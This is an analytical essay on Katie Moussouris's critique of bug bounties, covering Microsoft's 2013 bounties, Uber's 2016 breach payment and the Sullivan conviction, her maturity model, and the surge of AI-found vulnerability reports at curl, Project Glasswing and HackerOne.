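# Katie Moussouris's critique of bug bounties and its application to AI companies

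## How bug bounties work and what Moussouris built

A bug bounty is a cash reward for outsiders who report security flaws. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who created Microsoft's first bug bounties, argues that bounties are for finding flaws that an organization's own work has missed, but that many organizations use them in place of that work. She made this case in *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (2024), a Lawfare podcast episode by Wittes, Moussouris and Patja, where she described very small companies crowdsourcing security that they should have built in-house. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now run bounties, so her criteria can be used to assess AI companies too.

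A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could use to break its security. An organization that publishes a way for outsiders to report such flaws has a vulnerability disclosure program. If it also pays for valid reports, the program is a bug bounty. Marten Mickos, then chief executive of HackerOne, a company that runs such programs for clients, told the U.S. Senate hearing printed as *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs* (2019) that a bounty is a disclosure program with payment added. Both kinds of program have a scope, the list of systems and types of flaw for which they accept reports.

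In a penetration test, an organization hires specialists to attack its own systems under a contract that sets the limits, confidentiality and fee before anyone starts. A bounty hunter, by contrast, works first and earns money only if the flaw is real, falls within scope and no one else has already reported it. Moussouris compares this to a driver who reaches the airport and learns that there is no fare because another driver got there sooner. In a 2018 talk covered in Computer Weekly's *Bug bounties not a silver bullet, Katie Moussouris warns*, she called the penetration test the lower-risk way to learn about vulnerabilities and the bounty an "optional incentive". In *Bug Bounty Evolution*, a post on the site of her firm, Luta Security, she accepts non-disclosure agreements where pay is guaranteed but rejects them for bounties and unpaid programs.

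### One report, from discovery to publication

Moussouris's 2021 report on a flaw in Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations, shows the stages and how each can go wrong. She joined a room on one phone, logged in to the same account on a second phone, and used the second to leave the room. The first phone stayed connected, so she could listen and speak without appearing in the room, and moderators could not mute or remove her.

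Moussouris recounts in Luta Security's *New Clubhouse Security Vulnerabilities Could Happen to Any Growing Unicorn* that it took several emails and a few weeks to get the report to a human being. Clubhouse then invited her to join its private bounty, which ran on an outside platform. She declined because joining meant signing a non-disclosure agreement, and she asked that any reward go to charity. She eventually got a video call with the chief technology officer, who was handling security himself in a company of five people.

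The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, new and serious. About a week after its first reply, Clubhouse told Moussouris that it had fixed the problem. She tested again and found that she could apparently still be in two rooms at once. The full diagnosis came only after this retest, and it corrected both her diagnosis and the company's first fix. There were two bugs. When a user logged in on a new device, the app didn't make the call that should have ended the session on the old one. Separately, a delay in refreshing stored data made it look as if a user could still join a second room, a problem Clubhouse already knew about. Without the retest, the company might have closed the case without fully understanding it.

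Clubhouse had fixed the flaw and agreed to donate the bounty, but when Moussouris published her account, the platform had still not recommended an amount. She had given the company 45 days before going public, according to Input's *Clubhouse bugs let users vanish in rooms, disrupt them*. In the same article, a Clubhouse spokesperson thanked her and said the company had removed the vulnerability before it affected any users. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Moussouris later told Wittes and colleagues. She said other people had come forward to say they had reported the same flaw, some nearly a year earlier, and had heard nothing. Some had found it by accident when they switched phones.

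### What platforms do and what the standards cover

A bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd receives, sorts and pays for bug reports on its clients' behalf. Moussouris describes the product as a ticketing system with built-in payment and some triage. The platform's staff judge whether a bug is real and whether somebody has already reported it, then hand it to the client. Mickos told the Senate that clients decide how much to pay, and in his written statement he also left fixing the bugs to them, even when the platform manages the whole program.

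*Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Moussouris, 2021), a set of slides for a U.S. government workshop on software supply chains, shows how much "the rest" involves. Moussouris divides the work behind a report into three layers. The first is initial triage, which includes spotting duplicates and covers almost everything she credits platforms with doing. In the second, a security response team manages the case, talks to the researcher and investigates how widespread and how deep the problem is. In the third, product engineers choose a remedy and weigh it against the plans for the product. New programs spend most of their effort in the second layer and mature ones in the third. She says most organizations, including some of the richest, lack the people, processes and tools for the second layer.

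Two standards published jointly by the international bodies ISO and IEC describe the whole process of handling vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) covers how an organization receives reports about potential vulnerabilities and tells users about the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers what happens in between, in six phases: preparation, receipt, verification, remedy development, release and post-release. It also applies to flaws that a company's own staff find. It requires vendors to have an internal policy, which should name who is responsible at each stage and set a target schedule for repairs. Senior managers should provide the necessary resources. The process includes root-cause analysis, which traces a bug to the practice that produced it.

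In the Clubhouse case, the unanswered emails would fall under 29147 and the incomplete diagnosis under 30111. Moussouris tells organizations to start with 30111. She argues in the slides that everyone should be able to handle vulnerabilities internally, but that not everyone is ready to invite reports from the public, and that a commercial platform replaces neither standard. Revisions of both are under way. The current editions address vendors, while the draft scopes listed by Serbia's standards institute (ISS) in *ISO/IEC AWI 29147* and *ISO/IEC WD 30111* extend to anyone who practices disclosure or handles vulnerabilities.

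### Where the argument comes from

Moussouris co-authored and co-edited both standards. She had also seen an earlier version of the bounty boom as a penetration tester at @stake, which grew out of the hacker group L0pht and began selling professional hacking in 1999. By her account, she and her colleagues wrongly assumed that clients who paid to learn about their flaws would then fix them.

She then spent about seven years at Microsoft creating programs for working with hackers. She wrote the company's first formal disclosure policy, which also covered flaws that Microsoft found in other firms' software, and designed its first bounties. Later she was chief policy officer at HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. She also wrote the Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model, a scale for judging whether an organization can handle reports. Her advice to the Pentagon led to Hack the Pentagon, the U.S.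 government's first bug bounty, in 2016. She founded her own firm, Luta Security, the same year.

Moussouris's firm, Luta Security, gives her a commercial interest in the argument. It sells maturity assessments, as platforms sell bounties, and also manages disclosure and bounty programs for clients. It stands to gain whenever a company decides that it needs to prepare before inviting hackers in. This is a reason to check her claims about unready companies against other evidence. It matters less for her account of Microsoft, because she and her colleagues published the reasoning behind those bounties in 2013, three years before Luta Security existed.

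### Microsoft's 2013 bounties

About three years before the launch, Microsoft's executives had vowed never to pay researchers for bugs. They had little need to, because the company already received so many reports for free. Moussouris told Wittes and colleagues that it was getting 250,000 to 300,000 emails a year, excluding spam, that described potential security problems. She gave a lower range, 150,000 to 200,000, in her 2021 slides. Both figures count messages that someone had to look into, and far fewer would have been confirmed as vulnerabilities.

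Moussouris first argued for paying bounties on the basis of cost, but she didn't persuade Microsoft's executives. In Luta Security's *Celebrating 10 Years of Microsoft's Bug Bounties*, she recalls calculating that Microsoft could pay $5,000 per bug across Windows, Office and Internet Explorer, going back three versions of each, for less than $1.9 million. That budget would cover fewer than 380 bugs. The total was less than the company spent creating and testing a single emergency patch, but the executives compared it with what they were already paying for bugs, which was nothing.

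Microsoft reconsidered paying for bug reports because of disclosure deadlines. Some researchers sold their findings to brokers such as the Zero Day Initiative, which passed them to Microsoft at no charge but made the details public after 120 days, a deadline Microsoft did not control. Moussouris's managers agreed to pay for direct reports if she could show that more bugs were arriving through brokers than directly from researchers. She needed at least two years of data to prove a trend, and eventually had the evidence for Internet Explorer.

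The resulting programs opened in June 2013. Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013), the announcement that Moussouris wrote, offered up to $11,000 for critical vulnerabilities in the preview version of Internet Explorer 11, but only during the first 30 days of the preview. The short window was meant to get researchers to report sooner what they were going to report anyway. Researchers who found bugs in a test version tended to hold them until the finished product shipped. Many brokers did not buy flaws in unfinished software, and researchers who wanted only public credit had to wait because Microsoft gave credit in its security bulletins, which did not cover bugs that affected only a test version. Microsoft therefore had to patch many bugs at once just after each release, when customers were already using the product.

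Microsoft sorted submissions itself instead of leaving the work to an outside company. Its *New Bounty Program Details* (2013), by the security engineers Matt Miller and David Ross, listed a dozen people who would assess submissions, some of them outside researchers on contract, and gave a target of two weeks for confirming payment. Better reports earned more money and faster review, and Microsoft expected a good one to analyze the flaw's root cause.

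In those 30 days Microsoft paid less than $28,000 for 18 reports of medium to high severity, an average of under $1,600 each. Four of them described ways to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer. Moussouris adds that direct reports overtook broker reports again. These results come from the program's own designer, and they measure when and by what route bugs arrived, not whether the browser became safer for customers. She told the 2018 audience that the bounty focused researchers' attention but that the number of reports stayed as high as before. The case that made bounties respectable therefore doesn't support the hope that a bounty will reduce a security team's workload.

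The largest payment, up to $100,000, was for exploitation techniques rather than individual bugs. An exploitation technique is a way around the general protections that make any single flaw in Windows harder to exploit, and an attacker can reuse it with different flaws. One such protection stops a program from running code out of memory meant for data; another places code and data at unpredictable addresses. To qualify, a technique had to be new, reliable and general, work against the latest version of Windows, and come with a detailed paper and a working attack on a real vulnerability. Miller and Ross gave the example of "JIT spraying", which Dionysus Blazakis described in 2010. It gets a compiler that runs inside a program to produce large amounts of code that the attacker partly controls, bypassing both protections. Several software makers responded by building defenses into their compilers.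 Microsoft offered up to $50,000 more to anyone who submitted a practical defense along with the technique.

Until then Microsoft had often learned of new techniques from annual hacking contests, or from attacks already in progress. James Forshaw, a researcher at Context Information Security, won the first $100,000 bounty in October 2013. A Microsoft engineer, Thomas Garnier, had independently found a variant of the same technique, but the company paid Forshaw in full because his submission was of high quality and included further variants. Moussouris (2013), in *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty*, explained that Microsoft pays this much because knowing a technique lets it build defenses against a whole class of attack, which also protects other companies' software running on Windows.

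Moussouris did not think Microsoft had to outbid attackers for new techniques. Attackers had little reason to pay for them, because they could keep using an old technique with fresh vulnerabilities for as long as it worked. That argument holds only while the old techniques still work. Miller and Ross observed that stronger protections had already made reliable techniques more valuable. Each defense Microsoft built from a report like Forshaw's would give attackers more reason to pay for the next technique.

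## The Uber payment and the pricing of bugs

In 2013, Microsoft paid James Forshaw $100,000 for an exploitation technique through a program Moussouris designed. In December 2016, Uber paid the same amount through its own bug bounty to two people who had copied its customers' data. Moussouris objects to the Uber payment, which differed from Microsoft's in what the company got for its money.

### What Uber paid for

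Uber's bug bounty worked well by the usual measures. John Flynn, the company's chief information security officer, told the U.S. Senate in February 2018 that about 200 researchers had found nearly 100 bugs in a private trial before the public program opened in March 2016. By the time of his testimony, the program had helped Uber resolve more than 800 vulnerabilities for about $1.3 million. One researcher had found a way to run commands on a machine inside Uber's data center.

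In 2016, intruders used someone's password to get into a private Uber repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The code contained a working key to Uber's storage at Amazon Web Services, where the company kept database backups. Starting on October 13, they took data on about 57 million riders and drivers, mostly names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with the license numbers of about 600,000 drivers.

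On November 14 one of them emailed Uber anonymously and demanded a six-figure payment. Uber asked for a sample, confirmed that the data was its own, and within 24 hours found and closed the point of access. According to Justin Brookman of Consumers Union, the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, Uber told the sender that its top bounty was $10,000. The sender insisted on six figures, and Uber paid $100,000 through HackerOne in December. It did not disclose the breach until November 21, 2017. By then it had a new chief executive, who said that two employees who led the response had lost their jobs for failing to report the breach.

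Uber had already closed the hole, so it was not paying for information about a vulnerability. In written answers printed in the U.S. Senate record, the company said it had paid for the intruders' agreement to delete the data and their assurances that they had done so. The payment also helped Uber learn who they were, because HackerOne requires identifying details and tax forms before it pays anyone. Flynn said that people who have never heard of a company's bounty program often write in to ask for money, and that security teams try to steer them into it. But he conceded that a bounty was the wrong way to deal with people who had downloaded data and made demands.

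### What Moussouris told the senators

Moussouris testified alongside Flynn on February 6, 2018. Drawing on guidance the Justice Department had published the previous July, she first advised organizations to ask researchers for the minimum proof that a vulnerability exists and to state that they authorize nothing beyond it. Researchers should use test accounts where possible, and a screenshot may be enough to prove the vulnerability without passing on anyone's data. A program should also say what to do with private data that someone reaches by accident. Under these rules, a person who found the key in Uber's code could have reported it without going any further.

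Moussouris also told the U.S. Senate that bounties should not be negotiable. Uber published a maximum bounty of $10,000, but its program's terms left every payout to the company's sole discretion. She wanted a clear line between paying $10,000 for a bug and $100,000 for a breach. She asked why a hacker would follow the rules for a tenth of the money if companies call both payments bug bounties.

She also argued that the market was producing more bug hunters but not necessarily more bug fixers, and pointed to about 350,000 unfilled security jobs in the United States. A 2016 study had found that none of the country's top ten computer science programs required a security course. These figures show a shortage of defenders, but they don't show that bounties caused it. In her written statement, she said that more than 200,000 security jobs were open in 2015, when 94 percent of the Forbes Global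 2000 had no published way to receive a vulnerability report.

She asked Congress to fund security education in schools and to require it of computer science students. She also wanted fewer "Hack the X" bills, which would have agencies copy Hack the Pentagon, unless someone first assessed whether each agency could keep up with the work.

### Why defenders cannot outbid attackers

Moussouris divides the buyers of bugs into two markets. In the offense market, governments and criminals pay high prices for reliable bugs and attack code, and keep the flaws secret so they can go on using them. In the defense market, which includes bug bounties, buyers pay less and want the flaw fixed. The finder can usually talk about the work afterwards and build a career on it.

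Moussouris thinks defenders would damage their own workforce if they tried to match attackers' prices. They need people to write and repair software as well as people to find its flaws, and if hunting pays much better than developing, developers will leave to hunt. An employee could also plant a bug in a product and have an outside partner report it for the reward. She therefore told the U.S. Senate that defensive prices have a "logical ceiling", above which they start to create these incentives. A bounty should not rise in proportion to the harm a bug could do, nor should it reimburse the hours spent finding it; she called even a six-figure bounty more of a token of appreciation. Microsoft could safely offer $100,000 for a new attack technique because such techniques were so rare that its engineers could not quit their jobs to look for them.

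Mickos described pricing differently, saying that a bounty depends mainly on how bad it would be if a criminal used the flaw. The average bounty was about $500, and the highest a client offered through HackerOne was $250,000. Uber's $100,000 was therefore about 200 times the average but less than half the maximum. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, told the committee in a letter that Google had just paid a researcher $112,500 for an Android bug. EPIC thought $100,000 could have been an appropriate bounty for Uber too, had the emails not made it look like extortion. Moussouris likewise objects to what Uber bought rather than how much it paid. Uber received a promise from people who had stolen its data, not a technique it could build defenses against, as Microsoft had.

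Her ceiling is harder to test, because she gave no figure for it and her testimony cited no case of an insider planting a bug. To support her claim that hunting draws people away from development, she cited a HackerOne report that she said showed hunters earning more than developers, even in the United States. Uber's figures make that doubtful for the ordinary hunter. If more than 500 researchers shared $1.3 million over nearly three years, they averaged less than $2,600 each, though many probably worked on other companies' programs as well. At $500 a bug, a hunter would need 200 paid reports to earn $100,000. Bounties may draw away the most successful hunters, or developers in countries where software pays badly, but these numbers are not evidence that developers in general are leaving.

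The usual objection to a ceiling on bounties is that low prices lead researchers to sell bugs to attackers. Brookman made a mild version of this argument when he told the U.S. Senate that exploits can fetch several hundred thousand dollars or more on the black market, and that bounties give hackers a legal way to earn money from their skills. Microsoft's experience with brokers partly supports him, since paying for direct reports did change where researchers took their bugs. But this is an argument for paying something, which Moussouris accepts. It doesn't show that defenders could outbid buyers who get years of use from one secret flaw. Attackers also want reliable exploits, so many of the bugs that earn $500 probably have no other bidder.

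It is still unclear how many serious bugs companies lose by offering low bounties. Mickos cited a HackerOne survey of more than 1,000 hackers in which profit ranked fourth among their motives, and a 2016 study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a U.S. government agency, in which only 15 percent of researchers expected payment for a report. Both are better evidence about people who already deal with defenders than about people who sell to attackers. The Uber case doesn't support either side, because a higher published bounty would not have changed what the intruders did. Flynn understood that they knew nothing about bug bounties when they first wrote, and by then they already had the data.

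### How HackerOne and Consumers Union replied

Mickos declined to discuss much of the Uber incident because of legal proceedings, in which he said HackerOne was cooperating. He told the U.S. Senate more generally that bounties are for preventing breaches and that HackerOne does not respond to them. He said the platform doesn't see the contents of reports and pays when the client tells it to. He added that HackerOne's policies forbid extortion payouts, but he did not say at the hearing whether Uber's payment had broken them. A platform that pays on a client's instruction without reading the reports will struggle to enforce such a rule. In Uber's case, the most obvious warning would have been the amount, which was ten times the company's published maximum.

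He also argued that bounties are cheap. The Hack the Pentagon pilot cost $150,000 and uncovered 138 valid vulnerabilities, and Ash Carter, then defense secretary, estimated that an outside audit would have cost more than $1 million. That comparison leaves out the cost of fixing the flaws. Moussouris answered that organizations might do better to spend the money on staff who find and prevent flaws before release, though neither witness had figures to compare the two.

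Brookman had more sympathy for the hackers. Consumer Reports and its partners had written the Digital Standard, a set of criteria for judging the privacy and security of products. It lists bug bounties as good practice, along with promises not to take legal action against researchers. Brookman saw nothing wrong in itself with asking for more than a company offers, since the finder may reasonably value the work more highly. He noted that Uber's program page listed exposed Amazon credentials that gave access to drivers' documents among the flaws the company wanted reported. He was not sure from the public reports that the intruder had threatened to sell anything. He worried that if companies referred such people to the police, other researchers would stop coming forward.

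EPIC read the same emails as a threat. In one, the hacker reminded Uber how much worse things could have been if the data had reached the wrong hands. Brookman's argument works when a researcher has taken no data and thinks the offer is too low, because the company can refuse and lose only the report. Uber had less freedom to refuse because a stranger held records on 57 million people, so Moussouris's rule against negotiating is safer in this case.

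The breach also shows that having a bounty reveals little about a company's security. In 2016 Uber would have earned credit for having one, and Flynn told the U.S. Senate that his team had more than 100 people. Uber still kept a working key in its code, a practice that Brookman said was common and had caused problems for Uber before. He called bounties useful but no "magic bullet". Moussouris told Senator Roy Blunt that basic internal security work would have prevented this type of breach.

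Brookman saw an unresolved conflict between bounties and the state laws that require companies to tell people when someone obtains their data. A well-meaning researcher may access real records while testing, and notifying everyone affected could alarm them for no benefit. Moussouris warned against laws that would give companies a reason not to look for breaches. Neither defended Uber's year of silence, and Flynn said there was no justification for it.

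### The prosecution of Joe Sullivan

The silence led to a criminal case against Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer who had overseen Uber's response. Sullivan denied that the incident was a breach and said Uber had treated it as an authorized vulnerability disclosure, according to EPIC's letter. That was hard to sustain because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a 2014 incident that exposed the personal information of more than 100,000 drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons* recounts that Sullivan had made presentations to the agency and approved statements about the company's security. He learned of the new intrusion ten days after testifying to the FTC under oath, Security Magazine reported.

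On October 5, 2022, a federal jury found him guilty of two felonies: obstruction of the FTC's proceedings and misprision of felony, which means knowing that someone has committed a felony and concealing it. In 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. *Did a former Uber executive's conviction just make the CISO job harder?* (Carpenter, 2022) examined the verdict's effect on other security chiefs.

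Sullivan appealed on the law as well as the evidence. He argued that the jury should have had to find a "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the pending FTC proceeding. He also argued that if the obstruction consisted of withholding information, the government had to prove he had a duty to disclose it. The federal appeals court in California rejected both arguments on March 13, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber’s Ex-Security Officer Can’t Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025). It refused to rehear the case that November, and the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that he petitioned the justices on March 12, 2026. They denied the petition on June 29 without giving reasons, according to the court's *Order List* (2026).

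That refusal leaves the conviction in place but is not an endorsement of the lower court's reading of the law. The charges concerned hiding the breach, so the case doesn't make it a crime to pay a large bounty, or even to haggle over one. But calling the payment a bounty did not protect Sullivan from those charges.

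## Why finding bugs does not replace fixing them

Uber ran a productive bug bounty and still left a working key in its code. Moussouris uses the phrase "bug bounty Botox" for bounties that make a company look secure from outside while its internal security stays weak.

Moussouris described to Wittes and colleagues how an organization can receive a report, fix that one bug and close the case without looking for the practice that produced it. Its developers then go on making the same mistake, and the next hunter reports another example of it. Moussouris thinks the organization should trace each reported bug back to the faulty process.

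Cross-site scripting shows the difference between fixing a reported bug and fixing its cause. Moussouris wrote in *Security Should Be Smarter Not Harder*, her slides for a 2019 talk, that most bounty bugs were of this type. A website has the flaw when it displays users' text without making it safe, which lets an attacker insert code that runs in other visitors' browsers. The company can repair only the page named in the report, leaving the same flaw on fifty others, or it can change the shared software that builds its pages so that every page handles users' text safely. Either repair closes the report, but only the second prevents reports about the other fifty pages.

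In the same slides, Moussouris argued that breaches often came from simpler failures, such as online storage with the wrong settings, which companies neglected while they ran fashionable bounties. Senator Richard Blumenthal had made a similar point at the U.S. Senate hearing on Uber, citing an Online Trust Alliance estimate that 93 percent of breaches in 2017 came from poor practice, including failure to install updates, rather than from software vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities have since become a more common cause. In a May 2026 post for Luta Security, *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza*, Moussouris cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of breaches in 2025, up from about 5 percent in 2023. But most of the bugs they used already had patches that the victims had not installed, so finding those bugs again would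 not have helped.

### A scale for readiness

HackerOne released Moussouris's Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model (VCMM) in 2015 as a free five-minute survey, and her firm, Luta Security, now publishes it. The table condenses the version in the firm's *Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model* (2020).

| Area | Basic | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational | Executives support responding to reports and commit to security | Policy and process follow the ISO standards or something comparable | Budget and dedicated staff for handling reports |
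| Engineering | A clear way to receive reports and a database to track bugs | Separate tracking of security bugs, with a record of decisions and delays | Root-cause analysis and trends help remove whole classes of bug |
| Communications | A verifiable channel for sending advisories to those affected | Repeatable messages for researchers, partners, customers and media | Structured sharing with partners and coordinated release of fixes |
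| Analytics | Counts of bugs and their severity over time | Root-cause analysis feeds back into development | Live data on attacks changes the order and method of repair |
| Incentives | Thanks or small gifts, and a promise not to sue | Cash bounties, or rewards that only this organization can offer | Incentives that disrupt the markets for vulnerabilities |

Cash bounties appear in only one of the model's fifteen cells, the advanced level of incentives, where an organization can offer something else instead, such as a special tour. An organization could reach the basic level in all five areas without paying hackers. Microsoft's 2013 bounties, which drew reports away from brokers, would fit the expert level. In the model's terms, bug bounty Botox is signing up with a bounty platform before doing anything else, which earns a company credit under incentives and little elsewhere.

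The model doesn't exclude small companies. When it came out, Moussouris said in Threatpost's *Model Assesses Readiness to Accept Outside Vulnerability Reports* that a single developer could decide to respond to reports and set up a process for them, although the higher levels of engineering and analytics take more resources. The model is less useful for deciding whether a particular company should open a bounty, because it sets no minimum score for doing so. Luta Security also offers no data showing that organizations with higher scores suffer fewer breaches.

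### Clubhouse and Zoom

When Moussouris reported her flaw to Clubhouse, the company had a bounty, about 10 million users and $100 million from investors, but only five employees and no security team. She blames the investors as well as the founders. She says a growing startup prefers to hire another developer, marketer or salesperson, and opens a bounty as a quick way to find its most obvious flaws. She told Wittes and colleagues that such companies are "not necessarily wrong about that". But fixing the flaws may mean rebuilding part of the product, and a small staff is too busy with new features to do it.

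Zoom, a much larger company, had a similar problem. It was publicly traded and used both major bounty platforms, yet it could not keep up with the valid bugs they sent. Luta Security was already working with Zoom when the pandemic began in 2020 and reports surged. Moussouris told Wittes and colleagues that her firm helped cut open cases by 40 percent in about ten weeks, mainly by getting bugs fixed, and left processes in place to handle the volume. Luta Security's May 2026 post gives the reduction as 37 percent "in weeks".

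Zoom's case is good evidence that bug bounty platforms do not remove the work of fixing bugs, because Zoom was paying for two of them and still had a backlog. It is weaker evidence that Luta Security's remedy works, because both figures come from Luta and there is no comparison group. Zoom had other strong reasons to put more engineers on security that year and might have reduced the backlog anyway. A smaller backlog also doesn't show that Zoom had removed the causes of its bugs. That would depend on whether later reports described new kinds of flaw or the same ones again.

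### The case for a cheap first look

Defenders of bounties reply that they are a reasonable first step for an organization new to security, because they quickly and cheaply show it where its worst problems are. The organization can then build a security team around what it learns. Their best example is Hack the Pentagon, whose $150,000 pilot found 138 valid flaws at about $1,090 each. A $1 million audit would have had to find about 920 flaws to match that cost per flaw.

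Moussouris answers that the second step, building a team, "typically doesn't happen". A company with nobody to do the repairs has paid for a list of bugs it can't fix. She was less strict about small organizations in 2019, when her slides listed a bounty as a bad way to get a first outside report "unless you are teeny tiny". In 2024 she complained about extremely small companies that used bounties in place of security work. The two positions are compatible if a tiny company can fix the bugs reported to it, which Clubhouse struggled to do.

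Neither side has the evidence to settle this. The Pentagon's figures cover what hackers found, not what changed afterwards. Moussouris bases her answer largely on her experience with clients, and companies that hire Luta Security are more likely than others to be struggling. She herself complains that the industry doesn't measure outcomes. A fair test would compare organizations that opened a bounty before they had a security team with similar ones that built the team first, tracking how often the same class of bug came back, how long valid reports stayed open, and whether the organization hired people to fix bugs. If the organizations that started with a bounty caught up within a few years, it would be sensible to use one as a cheap first look.

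### Bugs found by AI

In 2019, Moussouris asked what hope organizations had against automated bug-finding if they could not handle the reports they were getting from people. Her concern was tested in April 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. In Luta Security's *Vulnapalooza* (2026), Moussouris wrote that finding bugs had never been the hardest part, and that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the model's potential discoveries.

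Her May post used figures from Anthropic's public dashboard for the open-source work. By May 22 the models had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers, who had patched 97, or 6 percent of those reported. Moussouris took the gap between reports and patches as a sign of a bottleneck affecting every organization.

The 6 percent figure was taken about six weeks after the project's launch, so it is not a final fix rate. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were much newer than that. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published the same day, Anthropic said it expected many more patches soon and thought it was missing some that maintainers had released without an advisory. It also said serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only bugs that have already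 been patched. At maintainers' request, 1,129 of the reports were sent without independent checking, so some may not have been real vulnerabilities.

Anthropic attributed only part of the gap to timing. It acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The figures Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard in November show what had changed after five more months.

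| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled but stayed low. New reports kept arriving, so the November rate is a snapshot too. But even if all 629 patches had gone to bugs reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those bugs would still have been unpatched after more than five months, well beyond the 90 days. The true percentage could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports duplicated one another and, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), stopped counting the duplicates. Even so, the 90-day window can't be the only reason for the delay.

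VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and only 15 of those were new since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported bug for which Anthropic knows of a patch. The dashboard's total was 421 when VulnCheck examined it in September and 629 in November, so maintainers had patched about 200 more bugs in that time, not 15.

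Companies that employ their own engineers can fix bugs faster than the open-source rate suggests. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers who ran another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic said these businesses were faster because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This supports Moussouris's view that what matters is the capacity to fix bugs, but not her suggestion that the same bottleneck affects every organization equally.

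She also describes writing patches as only half of the problem, since users still have to install them. She doubts that telling companies to patch faster will work when the queue is ten times longer than it was a year ago. She advises companies to expose fewer systems to attack and to get better at detecting intruders between a patch's release and its installation.

### curl and AI-written reports

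Glasswing's reports came from a company that had some of them checked, but many AI-written reports come from people who have checked nothing. According to an attendee's summary of her 2026 talk at the BSidesSF security conference, *The Tyranny of Optimization and the Stability of Automated Governments*, Moussouris described inexperienced users submitting bugs that an AI tool had invented. She said organizations were opening a wider mouth to take in "things for which you have no intestines". She also mentioned FFmpeg, a video-processing project that received AI-found bugs from Google. Those bugs were real, but there were too many for its maintainers to handle.

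Her main example of invented bugs was curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices. Its bounty had worked well for years. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that it had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019 for just over $100,000 in rewards. But he ended it on January 31, 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the money gave people too strong a reason to "find and make up" problems in bad faith. A developer wrote on dev.to that under 5 percent of the reports in 2025 were legitimate.

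According to the same developer, curl returned to HackerOne in late February without rewards, and by April the share of valid reports was again above 15 percent. Stenberg wrote on his blog that low-quality reports had tapered off since March as AI models improved, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*. The end of payments and the improvement in AI models came within weeks of each other, so curl's experience can't show how much each contributed.

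Better reports did not reduce the workload. By April Stenberg described a growing stream of good reports, nearly all written with AI help. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only as public issues since October 26, because of what the project called an "avalanche". Anthropic's reports added to the workload. Stenberg said in November that he had received 45 of them, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had examined or begun to examine, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity; VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment.

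Curl is unusually well tested, so its high rate of false alarms may not be typical. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the Glasswing findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Their figure also includes real bugs that maintainers already knew about or will not fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was still limited by how many findings people could validate. The service lets maintainers ask for scans and sort the results themselves, so they get findings sooner but do more of the triage.

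### HackerOne's figures and the case for human hunters

Bounty platforms report the same pressure. HackerOne co-founder Rice (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, a record and 76 percent more than a year earlier. The share that described valid, exploitable vulnerabilities stayed at about 25 percent. Valid reports therefore grew as fast as invalid ones, which contradicts the dev.to article's conclusion that the increase was almost entirely noise. For every 100 reports a year earlier, 25 of them valid, there were now 176, about 44 of them valid.

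Critical and high-severity bugs grew even faster, from 26–28 percent of valid reports to 32 percent. On the same scale, their number roughly doubled, from about 7 to 14. But organizations fixed only 19 percent more vulnerabilities than the year before. Even if they had previously fixed all 25 valid bugs, they would now fix about 30 of the 44 and leave 14 unfixed. HackerOne (2026) repeated these figures when it launched a product for validating reports, so it had a commercial reason to stress the surge. The figures are poorly suited to advertising bounties, though, because they show clients falling behind on the bugs they already have.

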